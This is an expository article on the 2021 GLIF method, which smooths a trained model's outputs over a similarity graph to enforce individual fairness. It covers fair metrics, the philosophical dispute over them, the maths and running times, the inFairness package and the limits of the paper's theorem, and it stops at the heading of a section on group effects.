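# Post-processing Trained Models for Individual Fairness: the 2021 Method of Petersen, Mukherjee, Sun and Yurochkin

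## Individual fairness and the task of correcting a finished model

*Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021), by Felix Petersen, Debarghya Mukherjee, Yuekai Sun and Mikhail Yurochkin, describes a way to make a trained machine-learning model treat similar people similarly without retraining it. The method takes the model's outputs for a batch of people and a graph of who resembles whom, then smooths the outputs over the graph so that neighbours get similar scores. Petersen and Mukherjee were equal first authors. Petersen was then at the University of Konstanz, Mukherjee and Sun were at the University of Michigan, and Yurochkin was at IBM Research. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

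The 2021 paper belongs to a series that Yurochkin and Sun wrote with various co-authors. Other papers in the series present methods for training new models to be individually fair (including SenSeI, which the 2021 paper uses for comparison), learning from data which people count as similar, or auditing existing models for violations. IBM's *Papers implemented*, a bibliography that sorts the series by purpose, lists only the 2021 paper under post-processing.

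### Similar people, similar outputs

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to similar individuals. For example, a model that scores job applications should give about equal scores to two applicants who submit the same résumé under different names, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. Group fairness requires a statistic, such as the share of applicants who get an interview, to be similar across groups.

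An employer can meet the group requirement and still fail the individual one. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a university that vets its majority applicants carefully and admits the same proportion of minority applicants at random. A hard-working minority applicant who loses the draw has good reason to complain. The reverse can also happen, because treating similar people similarly guarantees equal rates for two groups only if the groups are already close under the chosen measure of similarity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proved this in *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that introduced individual fairness.

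In the form that Petersen and colleagues use, the condition is

$$d_Y(h(x), h(x')) \le L \, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are descriptions of two individuals, such as two résumés, and $h$ is the model, so $h(x)$ is its output for the first. The distance $d_Y$ measures how far apart two outputs are; for a single score, it can be the absolute difference. The distance $d_X$ is the fair metric, which is small when the model should treat two individuals similarly for the task at hand. The positive constant $L$ sets the largest difference in output allowed per unit of fair distance. This constraint is called a Lipschitz condition, and it is global because it applies to every pair, however different the two people are.

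Dwork and colleagues wrote the condition without $L$ and for a randomized classifier, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. Fleisher gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric does not include wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. If a model gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, their chances differ by 0.2, twenty times the limit. With $L = 20$ the same pair would pass, so the constant needs as much justification as the metric. One pair that exceeds the limit is enough to prove a violation. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that under any notion of individual fairness, every violation should be provable from finite evidence.

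### Where the similarities come from

Dwork and colleagues left the metric for others to supply. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Their paper, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, offered two ways to learn one.

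The first, FACE, starts from groups of examples that people regard as interchangeable for the task. In the 2021 paper's experiment on biographies, each group is a biography and an altered copy, such as "He is a lawyer" and "She is a lawyer". BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each text into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The two texts differ only in a way that ought not to matter, so the directions in which their embeddings differ are directions that the metric should ignore. FACE estimates these directions by factor analysis and measures distance in whatever is left:

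$$d_X(x, x')^2 = (\varphi - \varphi')^\top (I - P)(\varphi - \varphi'),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are the two embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the directions to ignore. The biography experiment removed 25 of them.

The second way, EXPLORE, learns from people's yes-or-no answers about whether two examples are comparable. The algorithm searches for the distance metric that makes the collected answers most probable, assuming that the chance of a "yes" is 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows. FACE learns more from groups whose members differ only in irrelevant ways. But if the members also differ in something relevant, FACE tends to discard that too, and Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE where people agree less about what is comparable.

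Petersen and colleagues accept a metric from either source. Their method can also work without a metric, using an annotator's judgements of pairs, coded as 1 if the two people should be treated similarly and 0 otherwise.

The main practical obstacle is still obtaining the similarities. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes that experts score only a small sample of pairs, which gives a weaker guarantee. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, criticize graph-based methods, including the 2021 method, for assuming that the similarity of every pair is known. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, attribute the slow adoption of individual fairness to the lack of a metric. They learn one from questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which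 experts often find easier than giving a numerical distance. Their algorithm tolerates wrong answers, whereas Ilvento's earlier algorithm, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), needed perfect answers to such questions.

### The dispute over the metric

Fleisher's main objection is that whoever builds the metric must already know what is fair, and better learning algorithms do not remove that requirement. Fleisher compares two universities. At the first, a model trained on a biased committee's past decisions favors white applicants, and this preference even predicts success, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. At the second, the model was trained on decisions made under an affirmative-action policy that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can write a race-sensitive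 metric under which its model satisfies the condition perfectly. Only a prior moral judgement can distinguish the two cases, so the condition cannot define fairness.

Others have reached much the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that both sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct" and criticizes papers on individual fairness for playing this down.

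Dwork and colleagues had already conceded part of this point. They called justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and thought that in reality it would be society's best current approximation. Mukherjee and colleagues argue more modestly that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, so a metric can record that agreement and remove at least the biases everyone recognizes. Fleisher considers a similar defence, in which the metric is built from moral judgements people have already made and the condition is then used to find cases that violate them. Fleisher thinks this is a promising defence of individual fairness as a useful tool, but not as a definition of fairness, and sees two limits to it. If the judges share a bias, adding more judges will not average it out. And where a decision involves values that nobody can trade off on one scale,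 such as academic achievement and community, no single number can express how similar two applicants are.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, goes further and finds no principled way to choose the metric. Eva would instead compare groups, requiring the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap in how often the predicted trait actually occurs in them. This avoids the metric but has a weakness, which Eva partly admits. If a model swaps the scores of a strong and a weak candidate from the same group, the group's average stays the same, so further group criteria are needed to detect the error.

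The modest reply seems good enough for the uses in the 2021 paper, since few people would defend a model that predicts a different occupation when "he" becomes "she" in a biography. But a metric that ignores race or gender altogether rules out the second university's policy along with the first's. Fleisher makes this complaint about an earlier training method by Yurochkin, Sun and Amanda Bower, and it applies equally here. The BERT experiments also take their embeddings from the same fine-tuned model whose bias is at issue, so any bias outside the removed directions stays in the measure of similarity.

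Petersen and colleagues end by warning that enforcing a formal definition of fairness does not guarantee complete fairness from the user's point of view, because what fairness means in a particular problem is often hard to express exactly in mathematics.

### What a post-processor has to work with

A developer who has a metric can apply it before, during or after training, and each stage requires different access. Pre-processing changes the training data, so it requires that data and the ability to train a model on the result. In-processing enforces fairness during training, often through an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. It requires the training data, the model's parameters and enough computing power to update them. Post-processing changes only the outputs of a finished model. It is the least studied of the three. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness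 in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing.

In 2021, post-processing was already familiar for group fairness, for example as a separate decision threshold for each group, but according to Petersen and colleagues, the few existing methods for individual fairness were all in-processing. Practitioners had also largely stopped training language models from scratch and were fine-tuning public ones, often because they could not afford to train their own. The case for post-processing is stronger for closed language models, whose internals outsiders cannot access. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies post-processing to such models, though for group fairness.

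The 2021 paper's post-processor takes the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for $n$ individuals, the model's outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$, and either the fair metric or an annotator's judgements about pairs of individuals. It does not receive the model's parameters or the true labels, and without the labels it cannot check which outputs are correct. It returns a new list of outputs, $f_1, \dots, f_n$.

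Those requirements cover only the correction step. Someone must also produce the metric, which in the BERT experiments required embeddings from inside the model. A user with only an interface to a closed model would have to get embeddings elsewhere or pay annotators. The authors also tuned the method's settings on validation data, where measuring accuracy requires labels.

### The direct solution and its cost

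With these ingredients, the obvious thing to try is to move the outputs as little as possible until every pair satisfies the global constraint:

$$\min_{f_1, \dots, f_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_Y(f_i, \hat{y}_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_Y(f_i, f_j) \le L \, d_X(x_i, x_j) \ \text{for all } i, j.$$

This is a projection, which picks the list of outputs nearest to the original list among all those that satisfy the constraint. Petersen and colleagues adapted it from the optimization problem that Dwork and colleagues posed for building a fair classifier. For Fleisher's two college applicants, with $L = 1$, the projection moves the outputs from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.805 and 0.795, exactly the permitted 0.01 apart.

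A model that rejects everybody satisfies individual fairness, as Fleisher points out, but the projection will not turn a reasonable model into that one, because it stays close to the original outputs. It also cannot repair a model that scores everybody too harshly. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the nearest permitted list of scores always has the same average as the original. If a risk model overestimates every defendant's risk by the same amount, the corrected scores will be too high by that amount on average.

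The projection has two practical faults, and the first is its size. It has one constraint for each pair of items, so $n$ items give $n(n-1)/2$ constraints. Petersen and colleagues tried it on a small task in which a neural network rates words as positive or negative. The test set held 663 ordinary words and 94 first names, 49 of them popular among white Americans and 45 among African Americans. A fair model should rate all the names about equally, and the original network did not. These 757 items give 286,146 pairs, and the projection took 422 seconds on a desktop computer, while their smoothing method took 0.02 seconds. Their biography task has 78,686 outputs and therefore about 3.1 billion pairs, and they did not attempt the projection on it.

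The other fault is lost accuracy, which a faster computer would not fix. The scores of any two inputs may differ by at most their distance under the fair metric times a constant $L$, which is the same for all pairs. Two names are close under this metric but rarely at distance zero, so pulling their scores together takes a small $L$. The same small $L$ then limits how far apart the model may put "nice" and "ugly", although treating similar people similarly does not require that limit. Say two names are 1 apart and those two words are 8 apart. If the names' scores may differ by at most 0.5, then $L$ is 0.5 and the words' scores may differ by at most 4, even if the model had good reason to put them 10 apart.

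In the word task, the projection with $L = 2.25$ reduced accuracy to 89.4 percent. The smoothing method, which links only items that are close under the metric, satisfied the same constraint for every pair of names at a setting that kept accuracy at 95 percent.

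## Smoothing a model's outputs over a graph of similar people

Petersen and colleagues call their smoothing method Graph Laplacian Individual Fairness, or GLIF. It penalizes differences in outputs only between similar people, whereas the projection sets a hard limit on the difference for every pair.

### Building the graph

The similarity graph has one node for each individual in the batch. If a fair metric is available, it determines the weight $W_{ij}$ of the edge between individuals $i$ and $j$:

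$$W_{ij} = \begin{cases} \exp(-\theta\, d_X(x_i, x_j)^2) & \text{if } d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two people at distance zero get a weight of 1. The weight falls as the distance grows, at a rate set by $\theta$, and pairs farther apart than the threshold $\tau$ have no edge. An annotator's judgements are already coded as 1 or 0, so they are used directly as weights.

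In the paper's experiments, the weight of a pair depended almost entirely on whether its distance was within the threshold. Petersen et al. set $\theta$ to 0.0001 and could not distinguish the results from those with 0.001 or with much smaller values. The thresholds that worked best were 30 for the word task, 16 for the biographies and 0.4 for toxic comment detection. (These numbers are not comparable, since each task has its own metric.) With these settings, the weakest possible edge still has a weight of about 0.91 in the word task, 0.97 in the biographies and more than 0.999 in the comments, while any pair beyond the threshold has a weight of 0.

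The choice of $\tau$ largely determines who counts as similar. Petersen and colleagues chose it by searching 151 values between 0.1 and 100 on validation data, and report that neighbouring values did about as well. This is a normal way to tune a parameter, but it means that the line between similar and dissimilar people depended on both the metric and which value worked best.

### The objective and its solution

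For a model that gives each person one score, let $\hat{y}$ be the list of original scores and $f$ the list of corrected ones. GLIF picks the $f$ that minimizes

$$\|f - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, f^\top L f.$$

The first term adds up the squared changes to the scores and keeps the new list close to the old one. In the second term, $L$ is the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each person's total edge weight. Multiplying out gives

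$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \ne j} W_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The sum includes each pair twice, and the factor of one half corrects for that. Each pair joined by an edge therefore adds the edge's weight times the squared difference between its two scores. Pairs without an edge add nothing, however far apart their scores are.

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises gaps between neighbours relative to changes in the scores. At $\lambda = 0$ the scores stay as they were. As $\lambda$ grows, the scores in each connected part of the graph approach the average of that part's original scores, even for people linked only through a chain of others. The threshold $\tau$ controls how many edges the graph has. A very small $\tau$ changes almost nothing, while one large enough to link everybody pulls the whole batch towards a single average and ruins accuracy.

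To find the minimum, set the gradient to zero:

$$2(f - \hat{y}) + 2\lambda L f = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad f = (I + \lambda L)^{-1} \hat{y}.$$

The penalty is a sum of squares and is never negative, so the inverse exists and this $f$ is the only minimum. GLIF therefore only has to solve one system of linear equations. A variant, GLIF-NRW, uses a normalized Laplacian that reduces the influence of crowded regions of the data. That Laplacian is not symmetric, so the solution uses the average of $L$ and its transpose in place of $L$.

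### An example with three candidates

Petersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that decides who sees an advertisement for a Python programming job. The model chooses Charlie and Dave and leaves out Alice, although all three have Python experience. Suppose that the scores are 0.2 for Alice and 0.8 each for Charlie and Dave, that the cut-off is 0.5, that all three are neighbours with edge weights of 1, and that $\lambda = 2$. The equations are then

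$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} f = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.8 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is about 0.54 for Alice and 0.63 for each of the others. All three now see the advertisement. Leaving the scores alone would have cost 1.44 under the objective, and giving everybody 0.6 would have cost 0.24. The solution costs 0.21.

Now suppose the model had scored Alice and Charlie at 0.2 and Dave at 0.8. With the same graph and $\lambda$, the scores become about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.46, and nobody sees the advertisement. Dave loses it because the model gave low scores to two similar people. If those low scores were wrong, the correction has spread the mistake to Dave. GLIF uses no labels, so it pulls each score towards the neighbours' average regardless of which scores were correct.

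The group's average stays at 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and each candidate's distance from it shrinks to a seventh. For a group of $m$ people who are all neighbours with weight 1, the distances shrink by a factor of $1 + \lambda m$, so the same $\lambda$ shrinks the differences within a large group more than those within a small one. The two other candidates in the paper's illustration have no edges to anyone, so their scores don't change.

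Smoothing therefore relies on the model being right about most of the people in a neighbourhood. It will probably help if the model misjudges a few names among many, but probably not if the model misjudges most of a group of similar people and gets one right.

### Earlier uses of the penalty

Laplacian penalties were common long before this in semi-supervised learning, where they help a model use similar unlabelled examples to improve its predictions. Petersen and colleagues credit two papers with introducing them to individual fairness.

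*InFoRM*, by Kang, He and colleagues (2020), is the closer of the two and concerns graph mining, which includes ranking or clustering the nodes of an existing network. They first required that, for every pair of nodes, the squared difference between the two nodes' results not exceed a constant divided by their similarity. They thought this might be too restrictive, so they summed the condition over all pairs and used the resulting sum, which is the Laplacian penalty, to measure bias. They gave three ways to reduce the bias, by changing the input network, the mining algorithm or the finished results, and the last has a closed-form solution. So a method for correcting finished results existed a year before GLIF, at least for graph mining, although Petersen and colleagues describe the earlier work on individual fairness as all in-processing. GLIF can build its graph from a fair metric, so the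 approach can be used on the outputs of an ordinary classifier.

The other paper, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum's *iFair* (2018), uses a related penalty that is not strictly Laplacian. iFair learns a new representation of each person's data. Its fairness loss adds up, over all pairs of people, the squared difference between their distance in the new representation and their distance in the original data, excluding protected attributes such as gender. This loss increases when two dissimilar people move closer together. A Laplacian penalty does not, and on its own it would be minimized by giving everyone the same score.

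Two other papers resemble GLIF. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) starts from a graph linking people who deserve similar outcomes and learns a representation that places linked people close together. *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020) adds a Laplacian term for individual fairness to a procedure that repairs the links of a network.

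### Several classes, and one person at a time

A classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers, called logits, for each person, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The biography model, for example, produces 28 logits per text, one for each occupation. GLIF smooths the logits for each class separately over the same graph. The solution has the same form as before, except that $f$ and $\hat{y}$ are now tables with $n$ rows and $K$ columns.

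Larger batches are a problem for the closed form because it needs a matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. For the 235,842 texts in the comment task, that is about 56 billion entries, or some 220 gigabytes at four bytes each. Petersen and colleagues therefore use coordinate descent, which improves one person's score at a time while holding the others fixed. The only parts of the objective that involve person $i$ are

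$$(f_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f_i$ to zero gives the update:

$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\hat{y}_i + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij} f_j}{1 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}}.$$

This is a weighted average of the person's original score, with weight 1, and the neighbours' current scores, with weights $\lambda W_{ij}$. In the first example, Alice's score moves from 0.2 to $(0.2 + 2 \times 1.6)/5 = 0.68$. That is too high, because Charlie's and Dave's scores have not changed yet, but later updates bring it down. After ten passes, all three scores are within 0.003 of the exact solution. In practice, the algorithm updates randomly chosen batches of people. Petersen and colleagues used ten passes, which they found worked well on every dataset.

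GLIF is transductive, meaning that it corrects a whole batch at once and does not produce a rule for new cases. To correct the score of someone who arrives later, Petersen and colleagues keep the finished scores fixed and apply the same update once to the new person.

This shortcut can give different scores from processing everyone together. Suppose a fourth candidate with an original score of 0.1 joins Alice, Charlie and Dave in the first example, and is a neighbour of all three with weight 1. The single update gives the newcomer about 0.53, enough to see the advertisement. If all four had been in the original batch, the newcomer would have received 0.43 and Alice 0.44, and neither would have seen it. Two candidates with identical CVs can get different outcomes depending on when they apply, even though the method is meant to treat similar people similarly.

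### Why averaging logits suits probabilities

Squared distance is a crude way to compare probabilities, since it treats a move from 0.50 to 0.51 like a move from 0.98 to 0.99. For models that output probabilities, Petersen and colleagues also consider the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. Holding everyone else fixed, the update for person $i$ picks the distribution $p$ that minimizes

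$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{y}_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, f_j).$$

Give the person's original distribution a weight of 1 and each neighbour's a weight of $\lambda W_{ij}/2$, and let $S$ be the total. Collecting the logarithms turns the expression into

$$S \sum_k p_k (\log p_k - a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the weighted average of the log-probabilities for class $k$. The minimum is at $p_k$ proportional to $e^{a_k}$, so the update averages log-probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1. A person's logits are the log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every class, and the rescaling removes such constants. Averaging the logits therefore gives the same answer.

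With two classes, $\lambda = 2$ and a single neighbour of weight 1, the person's own output and the neighbour's count equally. If the two outputs give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the logits gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.70. The difference is greater when one output is nearly certain. For 0.999 and 0.5, averaging the logits gives 0.97, and averaging the probabilities gives 0.75. An overconfident model can therefore let a few people's outputs strongly influence those of their neighbours.

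The theorem is stated for the joint problem of choosing everybody's distribution at once, but the proof covers only this update for one person. In the joint problem, person $i$'s distribution also appears in the neighbours' terms, as the second argument of the divergence. KL is not symmetric, and the update leaves those terms out, so repeating it need not minimize the joint objective. With squared distances the two sets of terms are equal, which is why the neighbours' weight there is $\lambda$ and not $\lambda/2$. An appendix extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL, and gives a plain average of the outputs as the solution. For KL that average would be 0.70 in the first example, so the extension cannot be right as written.

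### Running times

Petersen and colleagues timed the methods on one CPU thread of an iMac, without a GPU. The times below are for GLIF; GLIF-NRW was usually somewhat slower.

| Task | Items | Projection | Closed form | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 757 | 422 s | 0.02 s | 0.08 s |
| Biographies | 7,870 | not run | 8.8 s | 30 s |
| Biographies | 78,686 | not run | not run | 4,569 s |
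| Comments | 2,383 | not run | 0.33 s | 0.94 s |
| Comments | 23,620 | not run | 228 s | 111 s |
| Comments | 235,842 | not run | not run | 12,200 s |

The closed-form solution's running time grows with the cube of the number of items because it inverts a matrix. The full set of comments would take about two and a half days, even on a machine with enough memory to hold the matrix. Coordinate descent's running time grows with the square, since each update may have to consider every other item as a possible neighbour. Increasing the number of comments tenfold, to the full set, made it take 110 times as long, or nearly three and a half hours.

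Most of those 235,842 items were altered copies added to measure fairness. Only about 8,190 were original comments. Judging by the times for 7,870 biographies, a batch of that size would probably take well under a minute, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for batches of a few thousand people. Quadratic growth is still a serious problem for a service that scores millions, unless the graph comes as a short list of similar pairs and each update can skip all other pairs.

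### The inFairness package

IBM's open-source PyTorch package inFairness includes GLIF as its only post-processing method. According to the package's documentation, *Post-Processing*, GLIF takes a fair metric, the data points and the model's outputs. The user also sets $\lambda$, $\theta$ and $\tau$, chooses between the two Laplacians, and selects either the exact solution or coordinate descent.

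For probability outputs, the package divides each class's probability by the last class's and smooths the logarithm of that ratio, which is equivalent to smoothing the logits. The conversion code, in IBM's *Source code for inFairness.postprocessing.base_postprocessing*, does not guard against probabilities of exactly 0, whose logarithms are infinite, so users need to adjust them first.

The package also falls short of the paper in two ways. It stores the distance between every pair of items, even for coordinate descent, as IBM's *Source code for inFairness.postprocessing.data_ds* shows. Coordinate descent therefore saves computing time but not memory, and the full comment task would not fit in an ordinary desktop's memory. The package also has no separate function for handling new people. A user can either add the new person and process the whole batch again, which may change everyone else's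 score, or write the single update by hand.

IBM's *Releases* page lists post-processing as an addition in version 0.2 of inFairness and fixes to coordinate descent in version 0.2.1. The *inFairness* page on piwheels dates these versions to 7 and 9 August 2022. Development seems to have stopped after version 0.2.3, which came out in April 2023 and was still the newest release in June 2026. At that point, the *infairness* page on pepy.tech, a download counter, showed about 2,600 downloads in a month, including automated ones.

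## Local individual fairness and what the theorem guarantees

The projection reduces accuracy, so Petersen and colleagues relax the global constraint to local individual fairness, which limits differences in output only between people who are close under the fair metric. Their main theorem connects GLIF's penalty to this weaker condition.

### Two forms of the condition

The formal definition is

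$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\limsup_{x' :\, d_X(x,x') \downarrow 0} \frac{d_Y(h(x), h(x'))}{d_X(x,x')}\right] \le L < \infty.$$

The fraction is the difference in output per unit of fair distance. The limit superior gives the steepest such change as $x'$ approaches $x$, so the bracket measures how sharply the output changes around one person. The expectation averages this steepness over the population $P$.

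"For practical purposes", the authors use a second form:

$$d_Y(h(x), h(x')) \le L\, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{whenever } d_X(x,x') \le \epsilon.$$

This is the global constraint with an exemption for every pair farther apart than $\epsilon$.

A model that satisfies the second form also satisfies the first, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a university scores applicants whose test marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the fair distance is the difference in marks. The model outputs 0.2 for marks up to 50 and 0.8 for marks of 51 or more, and its output rises linearly in between. The steepness is zero for 99 percent of applicants and 0.6 per mark for the other 1 percent. The average steepness is 0.006, so the model satisfies the first form with $L = 0.01$. But applicants with marks of 50 and 51 get 0.2 and 0.8, a difference sixty times larger than the second form allows.

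Squeezing the rise into a tenth of a mark makes it ten times steeper but affects a tenth as many people, so the average stays at 0.006. If the output jumps at exactly 50, the average drops to zero, because the chance of an applicant scoring exactly 50 is zero. A hard cut-off therefore passes the first form perfectly, even though it treats near-identical people on either side of it very differently.

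### What the theorem states

The theorem uses a fair metric of the form

$$d_X(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top \Sigma\, (x-x'),$$

the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ gives little weight to sensitive directions, such as the one that separates "he" from "she", and more weight to relevant ones. For a smooth model with a single score, the steepness around $x$ is at most $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\nabla h(x)\|$, where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the model's output.

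The inverse of $\Sigma$ turns small weights into large penalties. Take one sensitive feature with weight 0.01 and one relevant feature with weight 1. A step of one unit along the sensitive feature covers a fair distance of only 0.1. If the output changes by 0.1 over that step, it changes by a full unit per unit of fair distance, ten times as much as for the same step along the relevant feature. After squaring, the sensitive feature counts a hundred times as heavily:

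$$\nabla h^\top \Sigma^{-1} \nabla h = 100\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_2}\right)^2.$$

The theorem takes a fixed smooth function $f$ and evaluates it on a random sample of $n$ people. The edge weights follow a bell-shaped curve of width $\sigma$, which amounts to setting $\theta = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and dropping the threshold $\tau$. Write $s(x)^2$ for the squared steepness $\nabla f^\top \Sigma^{-1} \nabla f$ at the point $x$. As $n$ grows and $\sigma$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the Laplacian penalty, rescaled by a factor that depends only on $n$ and $\sigma$, tends to

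$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)^2\, p(x)\big] \ \text{for GLIF}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[s(x)^2\big] \ \text{for GLIF-NRW},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of people around $x$.

For a large enough sample, the penalty roughly measures the average squared steepness. If that is small, the average steepness is small too, which connects the penalty to the first form of the condition. Squaring also makes the penalty more sensitive to sharp steps than the definition is. In the test marks example, the average squared steepness is 0.0036 when the rise is spread over a whole mark and 0.036 when it is spread over a tenth of a mark.

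The two versions of the method differ by the factor $p(x)$. People in a crowded region have more neighbours, so more edges constrain their scores. If one region is ten times as dense as another, GLIF penalizes the same steepness ten times as heavily for each person in it. GLIF-NRW removes this effect and weights everyone equally. Petersen and colleagues point out that GLIF gives less weight to underrepresented regions, which is a drawback for a fairness method if members of a minority have few close neighbours. They also show that GLIF's limit still controls GLIF-NRW's, up to a factor of $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest density anywhere. If some region is very sparse, this factor is huge and the bound guarantees little for the people there.

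### How far the guarantee reaches

Petersen and colleagues conclude from the theorem that both penalties "asymptotically enforce local IF". This claim is stronger than what they prove. The theorem assumes that $f$ has bounded first and second derivatives, and any such function already satisfies the first form for some $L$ when $\Sigma$ is invertible. The theorem does not establish how small GLIF makes $L$.

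The theorem also describes the penalty for a function chosen in advance, whereas GLIF picks a new list of scores for each batch. Showing that those scores converge to a smooth function as the batch grows would take a separate proof.

Nor does the theorem bound the difference between two particular people in a finite batch. A crude bound does follow from the objective, since the solution cannot cost more than giving everybody the average score $\bar{y}$:

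$$W_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2 \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - \bar{y})^2.$$

For Alice, Charlie and Dave in the earlier example, this allows a difference of at most 0.35, and the actual difference is 0.09. But the sum grows with the batch size. For 1,000 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same $\lambda$ and edge weight give a limit of 6.7, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

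The other assumptions are that people come from a bounded region in which the density is never zero, and that $f$ is flat at the region's edge. The authors reasonably call these conditions technical and common in this kind of analysis, and they sketch ways to relax some of them. But a vocabulary doesn't meet the density condition, because it is a finite list of points and has no density.

The required rates are a bigger problem. For GLIF, the theorem requires only that $n\sigma^2$ grow without limit, which is not enough when the number of dimensions $d$ is more than four. The width $\sigma$ can then shrink so fast that almost no two people in the sample are within $\sigma$ of each other, and the penalty goes to zero whatever $f$ is. (The proof leaves a factor of $\sigma^{-d}$ out of the variance.) The result holds if $n^2\sigma^d$ also grows without limit. For GLIF-NRW, the theorem already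 requires $n\sigma^{d+4}/\log(1/\sigma)$ to grow without limit.

In the word task, the embeddings have 300 dimensions and the metric ignores 50 of them. With the remaining 250 dimensions, halving $\sigma$ at the same level of precision requires roughly $10^{37}$ times as many words for GLIF and $10^{76}$ times as many for GLIF-NRW. Embeddings probably vary along far fewer directions, which would reduce these numbers but would also violate the assumption about density.

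The experiments used a wide kernel. They set $\theta$ to 0.0001, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 71, far wider than any of the tuned thresholds, so the cut-off $\tau$ kept the comparison local rather than the kernel. The authors say their results carry over to a finite $\tau$, but they omit the analysis.

The written proof covers only Euclidean distance. It extends to any fair metric with an invertible $\Sigma$, because stretching the coordinates by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ turns that metric into Euclidean distance. But the metrics in the experiments remove the sensitive directions entirely, so their $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the limit in the theorem is undefined. The natural reading is that the penalty for any change along a removed direction becomes infinite. The theorem would then apply, in the remaining directions, to a function that is constant along the removed ones. At the finite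 settings used in the experiments, two items at distance zero have an edge of weight 1, and their scores can still differ.

For these reasons, the theorem is best read as an explanation of what the penalty measures. Experiments are needed to show whether GLIF makes the outputs for similar people more similar.

### The word experiment

The word task, which has 663 test words and 94 names, is the most direct check. Petersen and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 5,961 labelled words. They represented the words with GloVe embeddings, which are vectors learned from how words occur together. To build the metric, they took a separate list of popular baby names in New York City, found the 50 directions that best captured the variation among the names' embeddings, and ignored those directions.

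At the setting that kept 95 percent accuracy, almost all of GLIF's violations of the global constraint with $L = 2.25$ were at fair distances of 6 or more. Almost all of the 4,371 pairs of names were at distances of 6 or less, and none of the pairs violated the constraint. Because GLIF does not enforce limits on pairs that are dissimilar under the metric, it kept 5.6 points more accuracy than the projection, which fell to 89.4 percent.

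The absence of violations between names is limited evidence of fairness because, at a distance of 6, the constraint allows two logits to differ by 13.5, which is the gap between even odds and odds of about 700,000 to 1. The standard deviation of the names' logits is more informative. At the same accuracy, it was much smaller under GLIF and GLIF-NRW than under the projection.

It is also unclear how the boundary at 6 relates to the tuned threshold of 30 for this task. If the code compared $\tau$ with squared distances, the threshold would be about 5.5 in unsquared terms, which would fit the pattern well, but Petersen et al. do not say that it did.

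### Effects on groups

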